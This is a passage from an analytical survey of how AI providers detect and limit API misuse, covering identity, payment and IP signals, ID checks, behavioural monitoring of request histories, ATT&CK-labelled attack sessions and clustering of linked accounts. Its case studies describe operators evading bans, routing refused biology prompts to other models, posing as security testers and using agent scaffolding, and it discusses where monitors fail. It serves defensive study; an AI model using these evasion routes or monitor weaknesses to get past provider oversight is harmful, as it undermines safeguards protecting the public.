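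Unauthorised resellers pay with fake cards, stolen cards and virtual card numbers, which a bank or payment company issues on request. The holder of a stolen card will probably dispute the charge eventually. The dispute is strong evidence of fraud, but it may arrive weeks after the operator has finished. A provider could refuse every card from an issuer whose cards keep turning up on banned accounts, much as Google penalised certain phone carriers, but this would also turn away the issuer's honest customers.

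IP addresses are the hardest of the six to judge, because the number of people behind one varies widely. IPv4 addresses, the older kind, have run short, so many internet companies put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied these shared addresses at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as from other addresses, even though the median share of automated requests was almost the same (4.8% against 4.7%) and the mean was lower (7% against 13.1%). Sharing is most common in developing regions, especially Africa, and people usually don't know they share an address. Their classifier sorted addresses into shared, VPN or proxy, and single-customer with 98% accuracy, so a provider can check whether an address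 is shared before blocking it.

IPv6 addresses, the newer kind, are far more plentiful than IPv4 addresses. *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020) compared the two kinds on Facebook and found that IPv6 addresses had fewer users each, but that each user kept one for less time. Blocking an IPv6 address therefore harms fewer innocent people but stops being useful sooner. Li and Freeman recommend using either the full address or its first half, which usually covers one home or office network. Using either caught more abuse than using IPv4 addresses, with fewer false positives. The study can't show how long attackers would keep an address if left alone, because Facebook detected the vast majority of the abusive accounts within a day of the accounts becoming active.

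Providers also use IP addresses to refuse customers in countries they don't serve, and operators often get around this with a VPN or a rented server elsewhere. A connection from a rented server is mildly suspicious on a chat app, which most people use from a phone or home computer, but normal on a model API, because business software runs on rented servers. Device identifiers are also much less useful on an API, where requests may come from a server with no browser or phone to identify.

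### Account age and past use

An operator who loses an email address, a card or anything else picked at sign-up can choose another. An account's history, such as its age, past payments and usual kind of work, should be harder to replace because it takes time to build up.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared how well account history and text identify bots. The data were 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or bot, 43% of them bots. One classifier used 24 features of the account, including its age, how many followers and posts it had, and how complete its profile was. The other used 12 features of the text in the profile and one sample tweet, such as its length and number of links and hashtags.

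Katyal compared the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The account classifier had an AUC of 0.977 and the text classifier 0.830, so the first would score the human higher in about 23 of every 1,000 pairs and the second in about 170. A classifier that used all the features reached 0.981, hardly better than the account classifier.

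Katyal then simulated a bot operator who rewrites tweets to make them look human. The first simulation reduced links, hashtags and mentions to human levels and tidied up capitals and exclamation marks. On held-out accounts, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher simulation, Katyal replaced the text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The account classifier stayed at 0.981 in both simulations. The combined classifier fell from 0.984 to 0.978 in the harsher one, slightly below the account classifier alone.

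The experiment's design guaranteed that the account classifier's score would stay steady, because the simulated operator could change only text and the classifier didn't use text. The experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be for an operator to fake a good account history, or how much it would cost to buy one.

The gap between 0.977 and 0.830 is real but probably overstates how useful account history is. The text features were simple counts, and a classifier that could interpret the tweets might have done much better. The human accounts were also unusual. About 46% of them had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and at the time the badge went mostly to public figures and organisations. Such accounts are easier to tell from bots than the accounts of ordinary people with few followers.

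Thirteen of the 24 features describe the profile and the account's names rather than its history, and an operator can choose most of them freely. But removing either the profile features or the name features lowered the AUC by only about 0.001, while removing the features based on age lowered it by 0.010 and removing those based on followers lowered it by 0.006. The features that build up slowly therefore seem to have contributed more to the AUC.

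The results would also be worse on a platform where misuse is rare. At its standard threshold, the account classifier caught 88% of the bots and flagged 3.4% of the humans. In the earlier example of 100 misusing accounts among 100,000, a classifier with the same rates would catch 88 of them but also flag about 3,400 innocent customers.

The data are from 2017 and 2018, before language models could write convincing tweets, and may not apply to AI platforms. The bot accounts were nearly four years old on average, and the human accounts were more than six and a half. ChatGPT is only four years old, and many of an AI provider's honest customers joined recently.

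Katyal's test leaves out aged and stolen accounts, although Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old ones. They can also open accounts and let them age, which takes planning but little money if the accounts are free. Some people who misuse a model have a genuine history of ordinary work. A group of Russia-based freelancers opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May 2026 began using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found only ordinary freelance work on eight of them.

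Account age may be more useful for setting limits than for catching attackers. For example, Anthropic stops new API accounts from changing the context that comes before the model's reasoning in a long conversation, because attackers use such changes to extract the reasoning. Honest new users lose one feature but don't come under suspicion. Attackers have to wait until an account is old enough before they can try this. The delay matters less to attackers who open accounts continuously, because some of their accounts will always be old enough.

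### A ban that lasted a few days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how well the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and escapes the immune system. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention. Its developers also used resellers and accounts with made-up identities for their own work.

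Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The response went well beyond banning a single account, yet it delayed the operator by only a few days. This operator was determined and had customers to serve, and someone with less at stake might have taken longer to return or not returned at all. Cases in which the operator returns are also more likely to be reported than cases in which the operator gives up.

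The biology classifier seems to have had a more lasting effect than the bans. It blocked all the exchanges about the grant application, and the developers knew that their customers disliked such blocks. They had already built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model, and after the ban they changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. New identities restored their access to Claude but didn't get it to answer the blocked requests. The blocks didn't stop the research, and Claude gave editorial help with some of its later write-ups, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

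### When the good history belongs to someone else

An operator who steals an API key doesn't need to open an account. The key may belong to an established company with a valid card and years of ordinary use, which makes the thief's use look less suspicious. Anthropic lists three benefits for the thief: the key can be sold, someone else pays for the computing, and the activity appears to be the owner's.

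The hacktivist Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 spent a month attacking European political parties with stolen keys, found by searching public software packages where companies had left them exposed. The hacktivist rotated requests among the working keys, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, took AI keys from companies they had already broken into. They used one key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity service.

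These periods are long compared with the few days that the life-sciences platform needed to recover from a ban. The three weeks refers to a single key, but the hacktivist had several, and each may have lasted much less than a month. Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered either operation. Key theft, unlike most misuse of a model API, has a victim with a reason to complain, because the key's owner pays for the thief's requests. But a large company may not notice a small increase in its bill.

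Since the account's past looks good, the provider has to watch for a break from the owner's usual pattern. Katyal suggests the same approach for bought and stolen social media accounts but doesn't test it. The paper's example is an account that posts quietly about a hobby for six years, then posts coordinated political messages for six weeks.

Suppose a company uses its API key to send about 2,000 requests a day, usually give or take 300. The requests all come from the same two servers and are for answering customers' questions about deliveries. A thief then uses the key to send another 200 a day. The total of about 2,200 is within the normal range, so a check on volume finds nothing. But the extra requests come from an unfamiliar address and are about other companies' login pages. A check for unfamiliar kinds of traffic has a good chance of detecting them, even if the thief spreads them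 over ten keys at 20 a day each.

The signal will also flag owners who launch a new product, hire a contractor or move to different servers. It is weakest for resellers and large businesses, because their requests vary so much that almost nothing looks unusual. It probably works best for a key used for one steady task. One advantage is that the provider can ask the owner whether the new traffic is theirs, and an honest owner has good reason to answer.

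Replacing a stolen key shuts out the thief, unless the thief can steal the new one too. Anthropic found criminals who posed as a cheap AI service and persuaded customers to install malware, which kept stealing new login sessions after the victims had reset the old ones. Owners can reduce the risk by restricting a key to approved network addresses, as OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber. A thief who copies the key can then use it only by sending requests from one of those addresses.

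### Identity checks

A passport is harder to replace than anything in the table above, especially if the provider accepts each one only once. When OpenAI introduced checks for organisations in April 2025, each government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now states that a person can verify only one account or organisation, and that further attempts may lead to blocked access. An operator who wanted 100 verified organisations in a year would have needed about 25 cooperative people under the old rule, and would need 100 under the new one.

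OpenAI uses these checks mainly to control access to particular models and features, and people who fail keep the access they already had. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026. Signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and Anthropic bans accounts that don't pass.

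A check triggered by suspicion lets a provider act on a signal that isn't precise enough to justify a ban. The signal in the earlier example flagged 250 accounts, 80 of which belonged to people misusing the model, so banning all 250 would be wrong in 170 cases. Suppose the provider instead asks all 250 for ID, and 60 of the 80 fail or give up, along with 10 of the 170 innocent users (these rates are invented). Banning only those 70 accounts raises precision from 32% to 86%, but coverage falls from 80% to 60% because 20 of the people misusing the model passed the check. The names they gave may help if they return later, but the check has also warned them that something looked suspicious.

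Identity checks burden some innocent users more than others. Anthropic accepts only physical, undamaged documents, which excludes people whose only ID is digital or a temporary paper one. An ID photo and a selfie are also a lot to ask of someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a dissident, even though an outside company, Persona, holds the images and Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity. A blurry photo can cause a failure, so Anthropic allows several attempts and takes appeals. OpenAI doesn't allow its staff to override a result, and only some of its checks offer retries or appeals. If shared IP addresses help trigger the checks, people in developing regions will probably face more of them.

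The checks can also miss the accounts that matter most. In June 2026, The State of AI reported that Anthropic's requirement covered consumer accounts but exempted business and API customers. Anthropic's help page also lists what organisations must provide, so the exemption may since have narrowed. Even if it has, checking the owner of a stolen API key doesn't help, because the owner is a real customer and will pass.

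Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that used automation to pass identity checks on financial exchanges and marketplaces. The group also tricked people into completing genuine checks, then took over their verified sessions. A genuine check shows that a real person took part, but not who will control the account afterwards. The checks are still useful because continually finding new victims is harder than renting phone numbers.

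Neither company seems to have published how many people pass, fail or abandon its identity checks, or how many of those who pass go on to misuse a model. The closest available figures cover bans of every kind. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The identity checks began during that last period, but the rise could also come from better detection or from operators opening more accounts.

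Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true rate of mistakes could be higher, since some people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal. It is also hard to tell how many operators the bans affected. Someone who loses 29 accounts in turn adds 29 to the total, even if each ban delays them by only a few minutes.

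## Sequences of requests and the work they add up to

An operator who comes back with a new name, card and network address usually has the same job to do. The life-sciences platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days and went on serving the same scientists. The job is harder to change than an email address, and a provider that can recognise it doesn't need to recognise the account. But a job rarely fits into one request, so the provider has to look at many requests together.

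### From a record of requests to a score

A provider turns a user's history into a behavioural signal by recording the user's requests, summarising the record, labelling the steps and scoring the whole. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a web page might come from a developer testing the page or from a click farm, which makes money by faking clicks on adverts. The provider can't tell which from one click, but thousands of clicks on other people's adverts are much easier to interpret.

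In Anthropic's system, a model first summarises each exchange separately. An exchange can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), while its summary is only a few hundred tokens long. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can write a report on everything the user did, with references to the exchanges that support it. The model also assigns the user to a harm tier, which staff use to decide whose activity to review.

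When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. The reports on individual users are harder to check. A reviewer looked at the original prompts only after agreeing that the report suggested misuse, so the process was better at catching false alarms than misuse that the report had left out. And if the first summary omits a detail because it looked routine, the final report can't include it.

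Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, the model can flag harms nobody listed. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. But apart from people testing the safeguards, the worst misuse it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so it had not yet faced many serious adversaries.

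Agents make this kind of monitoring more necessary. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested four monitors, and all caught a smaller share of harmful computer tasks than of ordinary malicious prompts. This is probably because it is hard to infer the purpose of a single action, such as opening a folder. The monitors generally did better when they could also read the agent's reasoning.

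The length of the record also matters, because a burst of requests may stand out within an hour, while a slow change in someone's work may take months to show. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a risk score for customers who abuse a security product. The score combines data from several time scales, using automatic detection of unusual behaviour and rankings by human experts. The paper reports that the score makes finding abuse ten times more effective and far outperforms fixed rules.

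### Labelling the steps with MITRE ATT&CK

Free-text summaries are hard to compare, so people who study cyberattacks translate them into a standard vocabulary. The usual one is ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observations and maintained by the American non-profit MITRE (2026). A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as logging in with a stolen password. Each technique has an identifier, and many have narrower sub-techniques. For example, T1587 means developing capabilities, and its sub-technique T1587.001 means developing malware.

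Suppose a user gives an agent these six tasks over two evenings.

| Task | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|
| 1. Find out which of a company's servers are reachable from the internet | Reconnaissance |
| 2. Write a small program to run on one of them | Resource development |
| 3. Log in to that server with an employee's password | Initial access |
| 4. Collect other passwords stored there | Credential access |
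| 5. Use them to log in to two more servers | Lateral movement |
| 6. Copy a folder of customer records to an outside address | Exfiltration |

Lateral movement means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. None of the six tasks is conclusive alone, and an authorised security tester might do all of them. But together they look like somebody breaking into a network and taking customer data. The labels stay the same if the user rewords or translates every request. To change them, the user has to drop a step, do it by hand or use another company's model, any of which takes more effort than rewording. Opening a new account after task 3 doesn't change the labels either, but it splits the record between two accounts.

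The simplest score adds up points for each step. If the first two tasks earn 1 point each, the next two 3 each and the last two 5 each, the session scores 18. A user who makes 18 unrelated preparatory requests, at 1 point each, gets the same score without ever entering a network. Adding up points works even when part of the record is missing, but it ignores how the steps fit together. A provider could also check whether one step supplies what the next one needs, as when the passwords from task 4 open the servers in task 5.

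MITRE's catalogue of attack tactics and techniques changes, which complicates comparisons over time. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October describes version 20, which added techniques that involve AI. A provider has to relabel its old records before comparing them with new ones, or it may mistake a change in the catalogue for a change in attackers' behaviour.

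### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest public study of this kind of data. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and excludes other accounts banned for the same reason that lacked enough detail to label. The team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

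The data contain 13,873 observations, covering 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. The average is 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation probably means that an account used a technique at least once. If so, someone who asked once for help with phishing counts the same as someone who asked every day. The data also wouldn't show the order in which an account used the techniques.

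Most of the activity was preparation. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 84.4% used it for some form of defence evasion, such as disguising files. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES. It adds together three parts: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts instead, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Suppose someone with clear malicious intent uses Claude to build working malware, but investigators know of no victim. If the three parts are 80%, 90% and 0% of their maximum, multiplying them gives zero. Adding them with equal weights gives 57 out of 100. (These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't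 state its weights.)

Adding up scores makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, because a provider wants to find the malware before there is a victim. But a fairly high score doesn't mean that an attack worked or even took place. Guru and colleagues likewise describe the scores as measures of concern rather than predictions of success.

The study compared the scores with several features that investigators might use to pick out the most dangerous accounts.

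| Feature | Relationship to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Lateral movement | The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |
| Technical skill | r = 0.28 |
| Number of techniques | r = 0.27 |
| Interface (chat, API or coding agent) | No statistically detectable difference |

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. An r of 0.28 corresponds to about 8% of the variation in risk, and 0.27 to about 7%. The score normally includes skill, so Guru and colleagues removed that component before calculating the correlation to avoid partly comparing skill with itself.

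Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques actors used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic says this is because AI can now do the technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. The interface result is less surprising because 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so interface could hardly distinguish them.

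Lateral movement was the strongest marker, but its value is limited. The gap is about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and even if all 54 accounts were at medium risk or above, they would be fewer than one in five of the accounts at that level. Some related techniques, such as stealing stored passwords and installing web shells (which let an attacker control a web server remotely), were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group. Defence evasion was about equally common among high-risk and low-risk actors, so it does little to identify the most dangerous attackers.

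The mix of techniques changed modestly during the year, and the median was 16 techniques in both half-years. Account discovery (finding out what accounts exist on a system) rose 8.9% and automated exfiltration rose 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from preparing attacks towards working inside networks.

Yet the share of accounts scored at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. This increase may not reflect a large change in behaviour. Because the share went from a third to just over half, the boundary between low and medium risk must lie near the middle of the scores. If many accounts score close to that boundary, a small general rise in scores can move many of them above it.

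### How GTG-1002 chained its steps

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that shows what a count of techniques can miss. The group behind it, GTG-1002, which Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

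GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. But it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. It also relied mostly on common open-source programs for security testing, and it told Claude its operators worked for legitimate security companies.

The difference was in how the steps fitted together. The group had built software around Claude Code that took the results of one step, chose the next and kept track of the attack over several days. Guru and colleagues call this software "scaffolding". Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours looking for a weakness and building a way to exploit it, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

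This way of working leaves traces that a list of techniques doesn't include. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. It also sent Claude far more data than it received in text, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the model was analysing stolen information instead of explaining things to a person. A provider could look for long stretches of machine activity, broken by brief human approvals at the points where an attack becomes more serious.

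Some of these traces would be easy to remove. An operator can slow the requests down, although a slower attack gives the victim more time to notice. Giving up automatic chaining of steps would cost more, because the group would have to hire people to do the agent's work. Anthropic therefore argues that scaffolding is a more durable way to distinguish high-risk actors than their techniques are, and says the difference in techniques is "already eroding" as more actors use AI inside networks.

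That is plausible, but even the more durable signal may not distinguish high-risk actors for long. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GTG-1002's operating model had spread to every class of actor it investigated. Automatic chaining therefore no longer singles out the most capable groups. It may still help a provider find attacks, if the provider can tell them apart from the many legitimate jobs that agents now do in the same way.

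The case is also limited as evidence because Anthropic doesn't explain which measurement triggered detection or how long the group had been active by then. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to the sustained nature of the attack, which could mean a long chain of related steps or simply a lot of requests.

### Does the pattern last?

In the 832-account study, the median number of techniques didn't change and the common techniques stayed common, whereas IP addresses would look very different after a year. But the study was not designed to measure how long signals stay useful, and several of its features make it unsafe to conclude that behavioural signals last for at least a year.

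Like the threat reports, the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many operators changed how they worked and escaped notice. The two halves also contain different accounts, so a stable median shows that the accounts caught later resembled those caught earlier, but not that any particular operator kept the same habits after a ban.

The counting method may have contributed to this stability. The team extracted techniques from summaries, and a summary can include only a limited number. If the summaries were about equally detailed throughout the year, the median could stay near 16 even if the attackers had become more varied.

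Detection also changed during the year. As an invented example, suppose 400 high-risk and 600 low-risk actors misuse a model in each half-year. In the first half-year, the provider catches 100 of the high-risk actors and 200 of the low-risk ones, so a third of the banned accounts are high-risk. It then improves its classifiers for attacks inside networks and catches 255 high-risk actors and the same 200 low-risk ones. The high-risk share rises to 56%, almost exactly as in the study, although the actors haven't changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to the growing number of requests for work inside networks, but better detection could have increased that number too.

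The score isn't fully independent of detection either. ARiES draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, and automated safeguards also helped find the accounts. If a classifier became better at recognising lateral movement, it could both bring more such accounts into the study and raise their scores. Guru and colleagues also give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in the score, so lateral movement may be associated with high scores partly because of how they built the score. The study reports a version of the results with that influence removed for skill, but not for lateral movement.

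The study also had no comparison group of innocent customers, so it can suggest which banned accounts deserve attention first but can't give a false positive rate for any technique. Lateral movement might be a good way to rank attackers and still be a poor reason to suspect a customer, because system administrators routinely log in from one server to another. The data don't show how many administrators ask Claude for help with this, so nobody can use them to calculate the signal's precision.

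Finally, the data end in March 2026, and Anthropic published its findings that June. Before then, Anthropic had not said publicly that lateral movement marked out the riskiest accounts. It has since expanded its detection of the behaviours it identified, so attackers now have more reason to change them. A better test would apply an unchanged sequence signal to later traffic, as time-ordered studies do with malware detectors, and check the results against misuse that the provider learned about in other ways, such as reports from victims.

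### One request or a whole history

Controlled experiments can include innocent users, so they give a better idea of how much a history of requests adds. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied attackers who try to fool an image classifier by submitting one slightly altered picture after another. Their detector kept each user's recent pictures and flagged the user if the average distance between a new picture and the most similar stored ones was too small.

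Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it. They measured an attack's difficulty by the number of accounts it required, since the attacker would have to open a new one after each detection. They also suggested delaying each ban by a random number of requests to hide its cause. The detector caught the existing attacks they tried and remained effective against attacks they designed to evade it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) later derived upper limits on how much such detectors can catch and showed how detection trades off against false alarms.

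Misuse of a language model is harder to detect this way because the steps of a job needn't resemble one another. The six tasks in the invented session, for example, have little wording in common, so the detector has to recognise that they serve one purpose.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a user's history helps detect misuse. They wrote dangerous questions, mainly about biology, that well-protected models refuse to answer, and had a weaker model split each one into smaller questions that look harmless alone. For the simulated innocent users, they split up questions in the same way from a public test on sensitive subjects, whose questions the protected models do answer. This made the two groups harder to tell apart than if the innocent users had asked about everyday subjects such as cooking.

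The researchers first scored each request separately. For each user, they then kept a buffer of up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400, and asked a model to judge the user from the buffer. Keeping the 30 most recent requests instead worked badly when a user also sent many ordinary ones, because these pushed the suspicious requests out of the buffer.

The benefit depended heavily on the judging model. Using the buffer instead of single requests raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small guard model that the team had trained on examples of the attack, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. This means the larger model ranked an innocent case above a harmful one in 29 of every 100 pairs with single requests, and in 14 with the buffer. A history of requests is apparently most useful to a model that can work out how they are related.

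Precision was much less impressive. The next table gives it at thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of a harmful user's requests that are harmful | Precision with single requests | Precision with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 17.4% |

As harmful requests become rarer, judging requests separately becomes almost useless, while the buffer's precision stays between 13% and 19%, which still means that more than four in five of its flags are wrong. The paper's "FPR" column gives this share of wrong flags, not the share of innocent users flagged. A provider could use such a signal to choose accounts for review, but not to ban them automatically.

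The comparison probably overstates the buffer's advantage, because the single-request detector has to find individual harmful requests, which become rarer down the table, while the buffer only has to identify the users who sent them. In the last row, if the histories had at most 400 requests, fewer than one in ten of the harmful users would have sent even one harmful request, so the buffer can't have caught 90% of them by detecting such requests. Its precision may partly reflect how many of the sampled users were labelled harmful. The AUC results are better evidence that a history helps.

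The buffer also has the weaknesses of the detector that fills it. It keeps the requests that look worst individually, so a harmful request that looks ordinary may never get in. Summarising the entire history, as Anthropic does, avoids this problem but requires a model to read all of it.

All these results assume the provider can link a user's requests to one stable account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that this costs money and may create new patterns for a provider to find. In *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a detector given no information about who sent each request caught more than 76% of malicious goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

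### Whether the warning comes in time

A detector that needs a history of requests may recognise an attack only after the damage is done. AUC doesn't measure this delay, because a flag on the last step counts as much as one on the first.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured the timing of flags using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In each harmful transcript, they marked the window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the victims' passwords, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 is too late to stop the theft.

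Their best monitors had an AUC of 0.95 when users spread a harmful goal over several requests. But all 17 versions they tested were poor at placing their first flag inside the window, even though its median length was 10 messages. A monitor can therefore recognise harmful transcripts very well and still be unreliable at deciding when to interrupt one. The tests also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts, which is far too many for a provider whose customers are mostly innocent.

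For the tasks spread over several requests, this test used transcripts in which one model wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of its tool calls. Real servers return errors and irrelevant output, which might make the important steps harder to spot.

The other difficulty with acting in time is that rereading a history at every request takes a lot of computing power. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reduced this by running a low-compute check on each request and grouping the request with similar earlier ones, including those from other accounts. A language model reads related requests together only if one of them looks suspicious enough or if evidence builds up across the group. For about 99% of the simulated traffic, the extra delay was negligible.

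In tests on cyberattacks spread over several accounts, this monitor flagged the attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately. The tests included 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, and the advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew very large. A real provider probably has far more harmless traffic than that, so it should expect a smaller gain.

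Catching an attack earlier also means acting on less evidence. In the invented session, a provider that waits for task 6 can be fairly confident but has let the customer records be taken. After task 3, it has seen only a login that could be legitimate. A ban would be hard to justify then, but the provider could ask the user to verify their identity or show that they have permission to test the network, and hold back tasks 4 to 6 until they do.

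## Links between accounts run by the same operator

An operator who spreads a job over 1,000 accounts leaves only a small part of the record in each, perhaps too little for a provider to recognise the job. Running that many accounts by hand would take a large staff, so operators use software, which makes the accounts alike. They are active at the same hours, send requests through the same few relays, use the same few payment cards and fill in the same prompt template. The provider can see these similarities only by comparing accounts, since any one of them may look like an ordinary customer's.

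Social networks have the same problem with fake accounts. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* proposes classifying whole clusters of accounts rather than individual ones, because a fake account may have a real-sounding name and a believable profile. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that finds accounts controlled by a botnet even if they post nothing malicious. An AI provider needs methods like these because an account used for illicit distillation may send only sensible questions.

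### How SynchroTrap compares accounts

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram. In one example, 450 accounts advertised diet pills by uploading photos at similar times from a few IP addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were scattered over the week and came from many more addresses.

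SynchroTrap first looks for matching actions by different accounts. Two actions match if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and share something the attacker would find hard to vary. This could be the IP address they came from, or the page a customer has paid the attacker to promote.

The system then measures how much two accounts overlap:

overlap = matched actions / all distinct actions

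Suppose account A takes 40 actions in a week, account B takes 50, and 30 of A's match 30 of B's. Counting each matched pair once gives 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 distinct actions, so the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The score ranges from 0, when no actions match, to 1, when all of them do.

Finally, SynchroTrap links any two accounts whose overlap is above a threshold. A cluster is all the accounts that these links connect, directly or through other accounts. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and account C has 46 actions, of which 36 match B's and 16 match A's. C's overlap with B is 36/60, or 0.6, but its overlap with A is only 16/70, or 0.23. All three are still in one cluster, because B connects the other two. This is useful when an operator runs accounts in shifts and the first shift hardly overlaps with the last. However, one mistaken link can also merge two unrelated groups.

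Facebook had more than 600 million users a day, which makes about 180 quadrillion possible pairs. SynchroTrap avoids comparing most of these pairs by considering only accounts that used the same address or acted on the same target. It compares one day's actions at a time and adds up the results over a week. Facebook then discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, a cut-off its security team chose because almost all the accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

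### What Facebook found

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff inspected random samples from the five kinds of activity it covered and confirmed that 99–100% of the sampled accounts were malicious. Cao and colleagues could compare the results with those of Facebook's other detectors for three of these activities. Those detectors had missed 76% of the accounts SynchroTrap found behind fake page likes, 89% of those behind fake Instagram follows and 98% of those behind malicious logins.

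The high precision came partly from the cautious 200-account cut-off, which would have missed an operator with 150 accounts. The results don't include an estimate of coverage, so nobody can tell how many such operators there were.

Most of the account holders may also have been victims. Of the accounts that staff reviewed for promoting rogue apps, 29% were fakes. Attackers had taken most of the rest from real people, either with malware (43%) or by tricking the owner (21%). Facebook therefore challenged large groups of accounts with puzzles or text messages, and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts appeared a second time, because the attacker or the owner had passed the challenge.

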